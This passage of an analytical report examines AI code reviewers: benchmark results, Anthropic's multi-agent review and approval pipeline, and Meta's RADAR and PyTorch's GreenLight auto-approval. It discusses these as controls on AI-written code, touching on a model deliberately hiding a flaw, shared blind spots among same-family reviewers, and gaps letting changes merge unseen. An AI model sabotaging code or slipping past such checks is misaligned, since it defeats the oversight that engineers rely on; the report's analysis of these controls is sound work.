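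Vendors' counts of the bugs their reviewers caught are less informative than any of these results. Qodo's *Already Fixed, Too Late* reports 1,258 merged bugs that the company's reviewer flagged and developers later fixed. That total isn't enough to calculate the reviewer's detection rate or precision, which also depend on how many bugs it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

### Planted bugs and real ones

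Planting bugs makes a test easier to build, because the researcher knows where each bug is. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, made 100 samples this way, for example by removing a check for missing data from a short piece of code. They also collected 50 real changes from projects such as React and Flask. They scored five models by F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and is low if either is low. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

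The model's score of 0.066, which would make it almost useless on real code, conflicts with its result on CRBugBench, where it found 33% of the bugs in the open-source changes. Most of the conflict probably comes from how Kumar and colleagues chose their real examples. They used changes that *fixed* bugs and treated the lines that each fix removed or altered as the locations of bugs. They don't describe reversing the fixes to restore the original mistakes. If an engineer corrects an online shop's shipping rule, a good reviewer should find nothing wrong with the corrected line, but would score zero under this scheme.

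The answer key also seems to list far too many bugs. Haiku's results imply about 336 across the 150 samples. Each planted sample had one, which leaves nearly five for each real change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be refactoring, meaning edits that reorganise code without changing what it does. Haiku averaged two findings per real change, so even if all of them had been right, it could not have matched half the bugs listed for those changes.

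Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on Martian's 50 real changes, for which people had written the list of problems. Haiku scored 0.364 and found 41% of the listed problems. This is the strongest evidence that the answer key caused most of the collapse, since the model was the same and the code was still real.

The remaining differences also favour higher scores on CRBugBench. The best models tested on it are larger than any Kumar and colleagues tested. Its reviewers could explore the whole project, while those in the Kumar study received the edit and perhaps some surrounding files. F1 penalises false positives, whereas recall@5 ignores them unless they push the real bug out of the top five.

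Planted bugs make reviewers look better than they are, but the thirteenfold fall is not a reasonable estimate of the difference between planted and real bugs. The planted samples had a median of five changed lines and contained familiar mistakes, while the real changes had a median of 117 lines. CRBugBench confirms, using real changes alone, that bugs are harder to find in larger changes.

### Results on newer models

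Detection rates go out of date quickly. The best systems tested by Pereira and colleagues found about a third of known defects, and the researchers concluded that AI should assist human reviewers and not decide merges. Those systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and were given only the edit. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of defects in those tests and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench, so the low scores probably reflect the age of the models more than an unusually hard test.

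The closest equivalent to CRBugBench for newer models is a security test by a separate group based at the University of Illinois, described in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The group collected 265 real changes that had left security holes in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of them, it confirmed the hole by running an attack that worked after the change but failed both before it and after the repair. A reviewer received credit only for explaining the cause of the hole.

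Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, which is a statistical tie. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the same software as GPT-6 Sol, found 55.8%. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. This study doesn't measure precision either, and it covers only flaws that someone eventually discovered.

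Misdiagnosis remained the main problem. In 68% of misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used data transfer program, kept a reference to memory that the program would later release. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported a memory leak and the three GPT models reported a logic error. An engineer who checked for a leak and found none might reasonably dismiss the warning and merge the change.

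Specialised security software did not reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the security holes than the same model did in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. It also cost about five times as much. A security set-up from Anthropic found 7.7 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 alone, but it cost about ten times as much and produced many more findings to read.

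*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether newer models could decide on their own which changes to accept. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 47% of the wrong changes at its default setting and 45% at a higher one.

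These changes are harder than average because ordinary tests had already failed to catch them. An AI coder also judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting those 32 may have been right. If one incoming change in six were wrong, review by Opus at its default setting would, at the measured rates, usefully raise the share of correct changes among those accepted from 83% to 91%, leaving about one in eleven wrong.

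Shen and colleagues also found evidence that familiarity with public code may not always help a reviewer. Given only the problem descriptions, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from those descriptions, which suggests that it had seen the fixes in training. Yet when its reviews appeared to rely on memory of the fixes, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% otherwise. The model might both rely on memory more and make more errors when problems are harder. But if relying on memory causes the errors, training on public projects would be a poor explanation for CRBugBench's higher scores on public code.

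## How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

Benchmarks such as CRBugBench test an AI reviewer alone, but a company can add other checks that catch some of what it misses. Anthropic has described such a process for Claude Code, its AI coding tool. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. In March 2026, people still had to approve changes. By October, some changes could merge without a person's approval, and the team wanted most to merge with at most one person involved.

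### The reviewer Anthropic released in March

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a customer version of an AI code reviewer that the company already used itself. When someone opens a pull request, several AI agents search it for bugs in parallel. Other agents then try to confirm each suspected bug and discard the false positives. The system ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts an overview, along with comments on the relevant lines.

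Because a second group of agents checks every suspicion, the first group can report weak ones that a single cautious reviewer would leave out. However, the checkers may throw out a real bug, and the procedure is slow and expensive. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. Claude Opus 5 averaged about ten minutes and $3 on CRBugBench.

This tool raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. It found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. One of those small changes, a single line, looked routine but would have broken the login system of a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

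Those percentages measure how often the reviewer comments, not how many bugs it catches. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a mistaken finding without marking it.

In March, Anthropic said that its code review tool would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". Its August customer documentation, *Code Review*, also said that findings carried a severity but neither approved nor blocked a change. But Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had already told the programmer Simon Willison in a July interview that the AI reviewer was the only reviewer for some of the team's own changes to the product's "outer layers". Willison (2026) also reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that designated owners still approved every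 change to the core, including the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model.

### From first draft to release

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the process as it stood in October. An engineer might, for example, ask Claude to make Claude Code remember a user's chosen colour theme.

Most of the review happens before there is a pull request. Claude writes the edit, builds the program, and runs the tests and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. The team asks Claude for evidence that the change works, such as a screenshot to compare with the design. A second agent then reads the edit without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. That should make the second agent less likely to accept the first one's reasoning, although a misleading description or code comment can still cause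 it to misjudge the edit, as happened with the models in CRBugBench.

Once the pull request is open, the required tests run on each platform that Claude Code supports, and any failure blocks the merge. The AI reviewer searches for bugs as it did in March, but the checking agents now vote on each finding. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge, whereas findings in the customer product did not. This makes false positives more disruptive, since somebody has to resolve each one before the change can be merged.

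Next, a classifier reads the change and assigns it a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous blog post about the process, gives a documentation change as an example of the lowest tier. The theme setting might need one approval or none.

An approved change enters a *merge queue*, where the checks run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change applied. This catches two changes that are each harmless alone but break something together, such as when one renames a setting and the other still uses the old name.

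After the merge, the new feature usually sits behind a *flag*, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers on the "latest" release channel, and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the code with another change, or revert the original one.

These layers catch different faults. A crash on Windows should fail a test, and an annoying feature should draw complaints from employees. The later layers do little about a security flaw with no obvious symptoms, so the two AI reviews and the classifier's decision matter most for that kind of fault.

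### Which people remain

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, without an increase in reverts or incidents. Wang says this person can be the author. The team tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write, and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairing damage could use up the time saved on review.

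The goal does not distinguish between two different arrangements. If the engineer who asked for the theme setting is the only human involved, the change has had no independent human review. But Claude can also start the work itself. The team can tell Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, to watch for bug reports, write fixes, and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. An engineer who approves a fix without having requested it is an independent reviewer. According to Wu, Claude Tag was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests in July, but she didn't say how many of those began with an engineer's request.

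A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, regardless of the classifier's output, and an AI agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, lists these parts as billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that configure the automatic tests. The last two are presumably listed because other controls depend on them. A faulty updater might be unable to deliver its own repair, and an edit to the test configuration could switch off the checks for every later change.

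A fixed list is cruder than a classifier but harder to mislead. It works even if the description of a billing change makes it sound trivial. It misses dangerous changes outside the listed code, such as an edit to a shared function that the billing code uses, so the classifier has to catch those. If the classifier puts one in the lowest tier, the AI reviewers are the last to read it before the merge.

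People also judge whether a change is worth making. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, still wants lawyers to decide on legal risk, specialists to review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers to contribute taste. She wants people involved for their expertise, so a second engineer with no special knowledge of the code would add little.

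The team's rule is "You land it, you own it". This gives engineers a reason to take care, but an engineer can own a change without understanding it. If Claude wrote a theme setting and the engineer who landed it read only a summary, that engineer may be reading the code for the first time when they have to repair it at night.

### Fewer reverts per change, perhaps more reverts in total

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The merge counts and starting share in the table are invented.

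| Period | Merged changes | Share reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| September, if the share fell by 40% | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| September, if the share fell by 55% | 2,000 | 2.25% | 45 |

When merges double, total reverts go down only if the share of merges that are reverted falls by more than half. A drop of "more than 40%" may or may not be that large. The share better measures how carefully the team checks each change, but customers are affected by the total number of reverts.

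AI review may not have caused the fall in the share. Anthropic released several stronger models over those months, and these may have written better code. claudenews suggests that the team may have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents, and that flags may hide some failures. Switching off a faulty feature doesn't count as a revert, so flags could directly affect the figures. The figures are still good evidence that doubling the volume while people read less didn't quickly fill the product with changes that had to be removed.

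### Volume and a reviewer that stops a third

The number of changes per day has grown much faster in Anthropic's *monorepo*, a single repository that many of the company's projects share, though Claude Code does not. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day there in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may describe an unusually busy day, because the company's chart, reproduced in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2026), shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

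Even at five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working full time. At the prices Anthropic quoted customers in March, AI review of the same changes would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day, though Anthropic's own costs may be very different.

More changes also mean more chances for a bug to get through. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 10,000 would cause an incident without AI review, and that an AI reviewer stops a third of those changes, the share Anthropic estimated from its past claude.ai incidents.

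| Changes per day | Potential incidents in 30 days | Incidents after AI review |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 17,000 | 51 | 34 |
| 30,000 | 90 | 60 |

A reviewer that stops a third of incidents offsets a 50% rise in volume, but the monorepo's volume rose about sevenfold even by the more cautious comparison. To keep incidents at five a month with 30,000 changes a day, the reviewer would have to stop 85 of 90, or 94%. Actual incidents have probably risen much less than the table suggests, because many of the extra changes may be small or confined to research, and both the models and the other checks have improved since the incidents behind the one-third figure. But if the reviewer's detection rate stays the same while volume multiplies, incidents will rise unless something else makes the average change safer.

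### How the team improves its reviewer

After an incident, the team finds the pull requests that caused it, works out how the AI reviewer could have caught the bug, and adds those pull requests to a permanent set of test cases. According to paddo, the team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on that set. Wu said new models go through the same test, so the team can replace an old model without building trust from scratch.

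O'Reilly reports that the team also tested how much computing power to use for reviews by plotting the number of agents against the number of known bugs they found, and that it chose the version that used the most computing power.

A rising score on the incident test set shows that the team has dealt with past failures, but it doesn't measure how many bugs of new kinds the reviewer would miss.

The same limit applies to Wu's account of how the team decided where people could stop reading code. The team looked for groups of files in which the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues". This sensibly removes people first where the evidence is best, but the percentage can include only issues that somebody eventually noticed, and a single group of files may have few of them. If the AI reviewer had caught all of 20 known issues, the Wilson interval for its true detection rate would run from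 84% to 100%. Once people stop reading those files, the team also loses one of its main ways of finding what the AI missed.

AI review can also go on for too long. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, with the reviewer raising more problems each time an agent changed the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change. In March Anthropic had presented reviewing existing code as a strength, citing a change to TrueNAS, a storage system, where the reviewer found an old bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping encryption keys from memory. A reviewer that looks beyond the edit will find some serious old bugs, but it can also delay an unrelated change indefinitely. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the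 author to rethink the change.

InfoQ's summary adds that the team admits it lacks one control, but doesn't say which. One suitable control would be for people to read a random sample of the changes that merged without human approval. The team could then estimate, without waiting for an incident, how often the classifier and the AI reviewers were all wrong about the same change.

### A process with one model family

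The bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, which also wrote most of the code. paddo considers the process good but objects that several copies of one model may share a blind spot. Suppose each of three voters has a 20% chance of rejecting a real bug. If their mistakes are independent, a majority rejects about 10% of real bugs. If all three always make the same mistakes, a majority rejects 20%, and the second and third votes add nothing.

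paddo's evidence is a log of his own projects, where a model from another company reviews changes after Claude has passed them. In 51 such reviews over about five weeks, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed in 45, and a serious one in 29. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

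These results are weaker than they look. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of a single large change. Some code was added between the two reviews, so Claude could not have caught the bugs in it. paddo ran Claude at a medium effort setting, which probably made its review lighter than Anthropic's. He acknowledges most of this and calls the log a signal rather than a benchmark. The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. In the CRBugBench tests, merging three reviews by the same model improved results slightly more than merging three by different models.

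Adding a second model is still a cheap precaution. Bronsdon (2026) recommends it in *My Robot Army*, even though he is far more willing than Anthropic to do without human readers and tells developers to stop reading changes unless the code is truly critical. The objection to using a single model family would also be more serious if a model hid a flaw on purpose, a risk that Anthropic assesses separately.

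### Whether anyone has to understand the whole codebase

Wang acknowledges that code review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. InfoQ reports the October post's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. An engineer who needs to understand some part of it can ask Claude. Fung similarly said in June that the team used to look for the person who wrote the code and now asks Claude first.

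claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, objects that getting by without a complete model most of the time is different from nobody needing one. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team also needs a way to notice when a confident explanation is wrong.

The programmer Armin Ronacher raises a related problem in a July essay that Willison quotes. Before AI agents, an engineer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions. Much of the resulting delay was waste, but some of it helped the two find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. "This friction synchronizes people", he writes. Osmani, who co-wrote the October post, had similarly described in June how teams learned their systems by reading each other's changes.

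Willison argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, and that developers can be confident in a change by other means. This addresses the worry about bugs well, but not Ronacher's point, because a colleague doesn't learn how the storage code works from a passing test.

Anthropic is right that nobody needs to know the whole codebase. In a large product nobody ever did, and companies managed because different people knew different parts. But each important part needs someone who knows it well enough to recognise a bad explanation or a change that shouldn't happen. The owners of Claude Code's core seem to know the core that well. In the outer layers, which the AI reviewer handles alone, engineers could lose this knowledge without affecting the revert rate. The loss might then go unnoticed until an incident required someone to have that knowledge. The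 team could check for this by asking engineers to predict what a change in their area would break before they consult Claude.

### Claude Ship

In November 2026 Anthropic began selling much of this process to customers as Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the product as a response to the growing queue of unreviewed changes. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains Claude Ship's three agents. Code Review, which was developed from the March tool, is generally available. PR Steward, which looks after open pull requests, and Claude Approvals, which can approve them, are in beta.

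A developer can try the process on their own work with the "/ship" command. It saves the developer's edits, opens a pull request, runs a review, and fixes the findings that Claude considers valid. For up to seven days, it then handles failed tests, conflicts with other changes, and reviewers' comments. It won't save edits to files that appear to contain passwords or that set rules for Claude or the automatic tests, so the developer has to save those by hand. This restriction resembles the Claude Code team's list of protected paths.

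Claude Approvals applies a policy file, in which a company states how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on the size of the change or on a model's judgment of its risk. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. The software reads the policy from the main version of the codebase, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for itself. Once merged, the pull request could loosen them for later changes, so the policy file also needs strict protection. A company can begin in an "observe" mode, which reports the decisions the policy would have produced without enforcing them.

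Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation warns of several ways a change can merge without anyone but its author looking at it. If a rule requires one person's approval, the author can be that person. If it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without any human seeing it. Claude can also approve a change that no AI has reviewed, because permission to approve doesn't start a review. To prevent this, the company has to write a rule that makes approval conditional on a review.

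The easiest of these to overlook is that Claude's approval can now satisfy a GitHub setting that requires one approval before a merge. Many companies already use this setting to make sure that a second person agrees to every change. Anthropic's customer course *ai in the pr review loop* therefore warns that separation of duties holds only if the company specifically requires a person's approval, and tells customers to make approval by a designated code owner mandatory.

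## Automatic approval of low-risk changes at Meta and PyTorch

The Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide how many people must approve a change. Meta has a similar system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) and has published its thresholds and results. Changes that went through RADAR caused far fewer incidents than other changes, but RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so the comparison doesn't show that its AI reviewer is as good as a person. PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models that began at Meta, now has its own version, called GreenLight.

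### More code than people could review

Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that people can no longer read most changes. Over one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the average change that a person merged became 2.06 times as long. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

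### One AI-written change, from start to merge

RACER is an AI tool that makes routine edits to Meta's code. For example, if an app no longer sends birthday reminders and nothing appears to use the function that formatted them, RACER can delete that function. It works from *runbooks*, which are stored instructions for one type of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs checks and submits the result. About 3,000 RACER changes merge each week, 59% of them without any revision by a person.

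RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change, because the rules depend on the author. For a RACER change, it checks the runbook's record over the previous 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, had few changes reverted and few rejected by human reviewers, and had at least a minimum number merged.

Adams and colleagues don't give that minimum, though the strength of the record depends on it. After 300 changes without an incident, a runbook's true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes. RADAR allows a single runbook up to 2,000 changes a day, and at that volume a 1% rate would mean 20 incidents daily. Meta therefore starts runbooks on much lower daily caps and raises the caps of runbooks with good records. If a runbook begins to produce bad changes, perhaps after an update to the model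 behind it, the cap limits how many can merge before someone notices.

A denylist permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive code. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI doesn't alter the testing system unsupervised. The Claude Code team protects its test configuration for a similar reason.

The birthday change then has to satisfy some fixed rules. It can't touch open-source code, code that already requires extra reviewers, or code covered by US financial-reporting rules, which require a company to show auditors that it controls changes to that code.

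The change then gets a *Diff Risk Score*, which predicts how likely it is to cause an incident. A version of Llama that Meta trained further for this task produces the score from the code and information about the change. Meta says it used the score early on to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams stopped merging changes. During a large partner event in 2024, Meta reports that it used the score to merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with "minimal production impact".

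RADAR uses the score to rank changes by risk. If Meta sorted 1,000 changes from safest to riskiest, a threshold of P20 would admit the safest 200 and P50 the safest 500. RACER runbooks with strong records get P50, and others get P20. These percentiles don't measure the probability of an incident. A change at P50 is riskier than half of all changes, but its chance of causing an incident might be one in a thousand or one in a million. If changes became riskier overall and Meta recalculated the ranking, the same threshold would admit riskier changes than before.

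An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky types. The safe types include deleting unused code, formatting, comments, extra logging, new tests, and reorganisation that doesn't change the program's behaviour. The risky ones include bugs, security holes, possible slowdowns, large structural changes, and anything that would take a lot of effort to review. To approve the change, the AI reviewer must put every edit in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. The confidence figure is the model's own estimate, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that score 8 or more turn out to be faulty.

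Deleting the birthday function could break a scheduled job that still calls it by a name the job builds at runtime. A search of the code would find no caller, and the edit would be described as dead-code removal, which is on the safe list. The reviewer would have to realise that this description was wrong. In the CRBugBench tests, every model endorsed a faulty condition in Selenium that had an equally misleading description.

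The birthday change goes to a human reviewer if it fails any stage, including the automatic checks. Otherwise, it merges after a delay during which a person can reject it, but nobody has to read it.

The stages are stricter in some parts of the company than in others. In one part, which the paper calls OrgA, the risk threshold for bots is so loose that RADAR effectively relies on the AI reviewer. But the paper also gives thresholds of P50 and P20 for OrgA's runbooks, so the practice may have changed over time or may differ between tools.

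### Rules for other authors

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Does the AI reviewer read each change? | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | None | No | None |
| AI tool that edits many files | P20 | Yes | None |
| RACER runbook | P20, or P50 with a strong record | Yes | None |
| Person | P5 | Yes | After the merge, or none |

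The programs in the first row make the same edit throughout the codebase, such as renaming a function. Each program needs approval only once, and its changes can then merge without a risk score or an AI review. Edits written by a language model may differ from one another, so RADAR examines each one separately.

The default threshold for people is the strictest, presumably because a runbook repeats one type of edit while people make many types. The person making the change must work in an engineering or data role, or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must also belong to an on-call rotation. Engineering interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. RADAR also rejects changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain kinds of files.

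A human author's change goes through two steps. If it passes the first, RADAR Verification, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, so a bug may reach users before the colleague finds it. The second, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't describe, and can waive the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

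That choice partly answers the developers in DX's *what are code reviews even for* who object to AI that merges changes by itself. One said, "I don't want AI to just act as a red-light / green-light". However, RADAR does act much like that for changes by bots.

### What Meta reports

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. It has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and led to incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Both differences are far too large to be explained by chance, but Adams and colleagues, who all work at Meta, don't publish the number of incidents or the underlying rates.

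Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes in a week, and 26.31% of changes passed RADAR Verification. The approval rate can exceed 50% because eligible changes are probably safer than average and some skip the risk score.

The figures Adams and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that relaxing the threshold increased the number of automatic approvals "without degrading safety". They give no approval rate from before the switch, so the size of the gain is unknown. The revert and incident rates are averages over all 535,000 changes, so they could mask a rise after the switch. The most useful figure would be the incident rate among changes ranked between P25 and P50, which the old threshold would have excluded from automatic approval.

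The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure is probably the difference between the two times divided by the shorter one. For example, if a change took 10 hours with RADAR and 43 hours with human review, human review would take 330% longer, and the reduction would be 77%. If the figure instead means that human review took 3.3 times as long, the times would be 10 and 33 hours, a reduction of 70%.

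The median time that changes spent waiting for review and being reviewed fell by only 35%, and the paper doesn't explain why the two results differ so much. Some of the saving would also have happened without RADAR, because a person can review the deletion of an unused function faster than a new payment system.

Code review also spreads knowledge between engineers, as it does on the Claude Code team, and automatic approval loses some of that benefit. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis that found the loss acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They give no figures from the analysis and warn that its conclusion may not hold as RADAR takes on more changes.

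### Would these changes have been safe anyway?

*RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about the system, attributes the low revert rate to selection bias. RADAR approves only changes it has classified as low-risk, and these should fail less often than other changes even if nobody reviews either group.

Meta's own work on risk scores suggests how large this effect could be. Abreu, Murali and colleagues point out in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) that holding back a random 10% of changes would catch 10% of incidents on average. A useful score catches more, and Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The table applies these percentages to an invented total of 100,000 changes and 100 incidents.

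| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Other 90% | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

The riskiest 10% of changes have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if both groups get the same review. A company that automatically approved the other 90% and compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that automatic approval was 13.5 times safer.

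RADAR's thresholds usually admit at most half of all changes. If incidents become steadily more common as the score rises, the safest 50,000 changes in this example would cause at most 22 incidents, and the other 50,000 would cause at least 78. The score alone would then make the safer half's incident rate less than a third of the riskier half's. For the score to explain all of Meta's one-fiftieth figure, the safer half would have to cause only about two of the 100 incidents.

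RADAR uses other filters besides the score. It excludes any runbook with an incident in the past 60 days, and much of what remains is simple maintenance, such as removing unused code. The AI reviewer also sends any change it finds complicated to a person, whether or not the change contains a bug. This selection could account for most of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much.

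They also don't show how AI-written changes performed. RACER's 3,000 merged changes a week come to about 430 a day, while RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day. RACER's changes are probably a small part of the total, which also includes changes by people and other tools. Good results from very safe changes, such as those made by a renaming program, could therefore hide poor results from RACER.

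The published revert and incident rates cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those went to human reviewers, and others may never have merged, so they could not have caused incidents. If none of the 38% led to a revert or an incident, the rates for automatically merged changes would be about 1.6 times the published ones, or 54% of the ordinary revert rate and one thirty-first of the ordinary incident rate. If the changes that went to human reviewers caused most of the reverts and incidents, the rates for automatically merged changes would be lower than the published ones.

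A footnote contains more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means that human review would not have caught them. This is an incident replay in reverse, because it tests whether people would have caught what the automated system missed. Hindsight usually makes a bug look easier to spot, which should have made the experts more likely to credit human reviewers. Their verdict is therefore fairly good evidence for RADAR, although there may have been only a few incidents and the paper doesn't describe how the experts judged them.

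Whatever the reason for the low incident rate, it also limits how much human review could add. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary changes causes an incident, so that the rate for RADAR's changes is one in 50,000. Even a perfect human reviewer would have to read 50,000 of RADAR's changes, on average, to prevent one incident. At five minutes each, that would take more than 4,000 hours, which the reviewer could use for riskier changes.

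This is the best argument for automatic approval, and it would hold even if RADAR's AI reviewer contributed little. But it depends on the changes staying harmless as Meta makes more of them eligible, and it covers only failures that someone noticed and recorded. It also doesn't apply to sabotage, and Adams and colleagues report no tests with deliberately harmful changes.

### How to isolate the effect of review

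Meta could measure what human reviewers add by randomly selecting half of the changes that RADAR is ready to merge and sending them to human review. The reviewers should not know that RADAR has approved them. The other half would merge as usual. Since the two groups would be equally risky on average, a clear difference in their revert rates would come from the human review.

The AI reviewer needs a separate test. Meta could take changes that had passed the fixed rules and the risk score, record the AI reviewer's decision on each, and send them all to human reviewers regardless. If people found many more bugs in the changes the AI reviewer rejected than in those it approved, the AI reviewer would be detecting problems that the earlier filters had missed. Every change would still have a human reviewer before merging, so the test would add little risk.

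In an earlier randomised experiment at Meta, Garberson, Mockus and colleagues used more than 15,000 changes to test the effect of suggesting an additional reviewer for risky ones. An experiment on RADAR that counted only incidents would need to be much larger. With 15,000 automatic merges a day, 60 days would provide 450,000 changes for each of two groups. At one incident per 50,000 changes, the group without human review would have about nine incidents. If human reviewers prevented a third of these, the other group would have about six, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

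Comparing reverts, which are more common, would give a clearer result, as would counting the bugs reviewers found in their half. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* compares low-risk changes with and without a human reviewer, which is closer to this design than Meta's paper is.

### PyTorch GreenLight

InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve changes by its maintainers, the people responsible for parts of the project. Since September, administrators of other projects have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer approve changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the option is off by default.

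PyTorch set out its plan for an open-source version of RADAR in a May playbook on AI coding. The plan limits automatic approval to changes written by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the same files. PyTorch (2026) describes RADAR as "predicated on trust of the author" and says the aim is to remove delays for changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

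The playbook also bars unreviewed AI-generated code from PyTorch's main repository. Developers who use AI instead of writing code by hand should read every line and take responsibility for it. Under these rules, GreenLight would replace the second reader, but the developer would still read the code. RADAR goes further by allowing some AI-written changes at Meta to merge without a human reading them.

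GreenLight also goes further than RADAR by covering open-source code, which RADAR excludes. The playbook describes RADAR's approvals inside Meta as good, but that experience may not carry over to PyTorch. Adams and colleagues warn that RADAR may not work as well where testing is less reliable or releases are less gradual. Meta can also undo a faulty change on its own servers, whereas people install PyTorch on machines that the project doesn't control.

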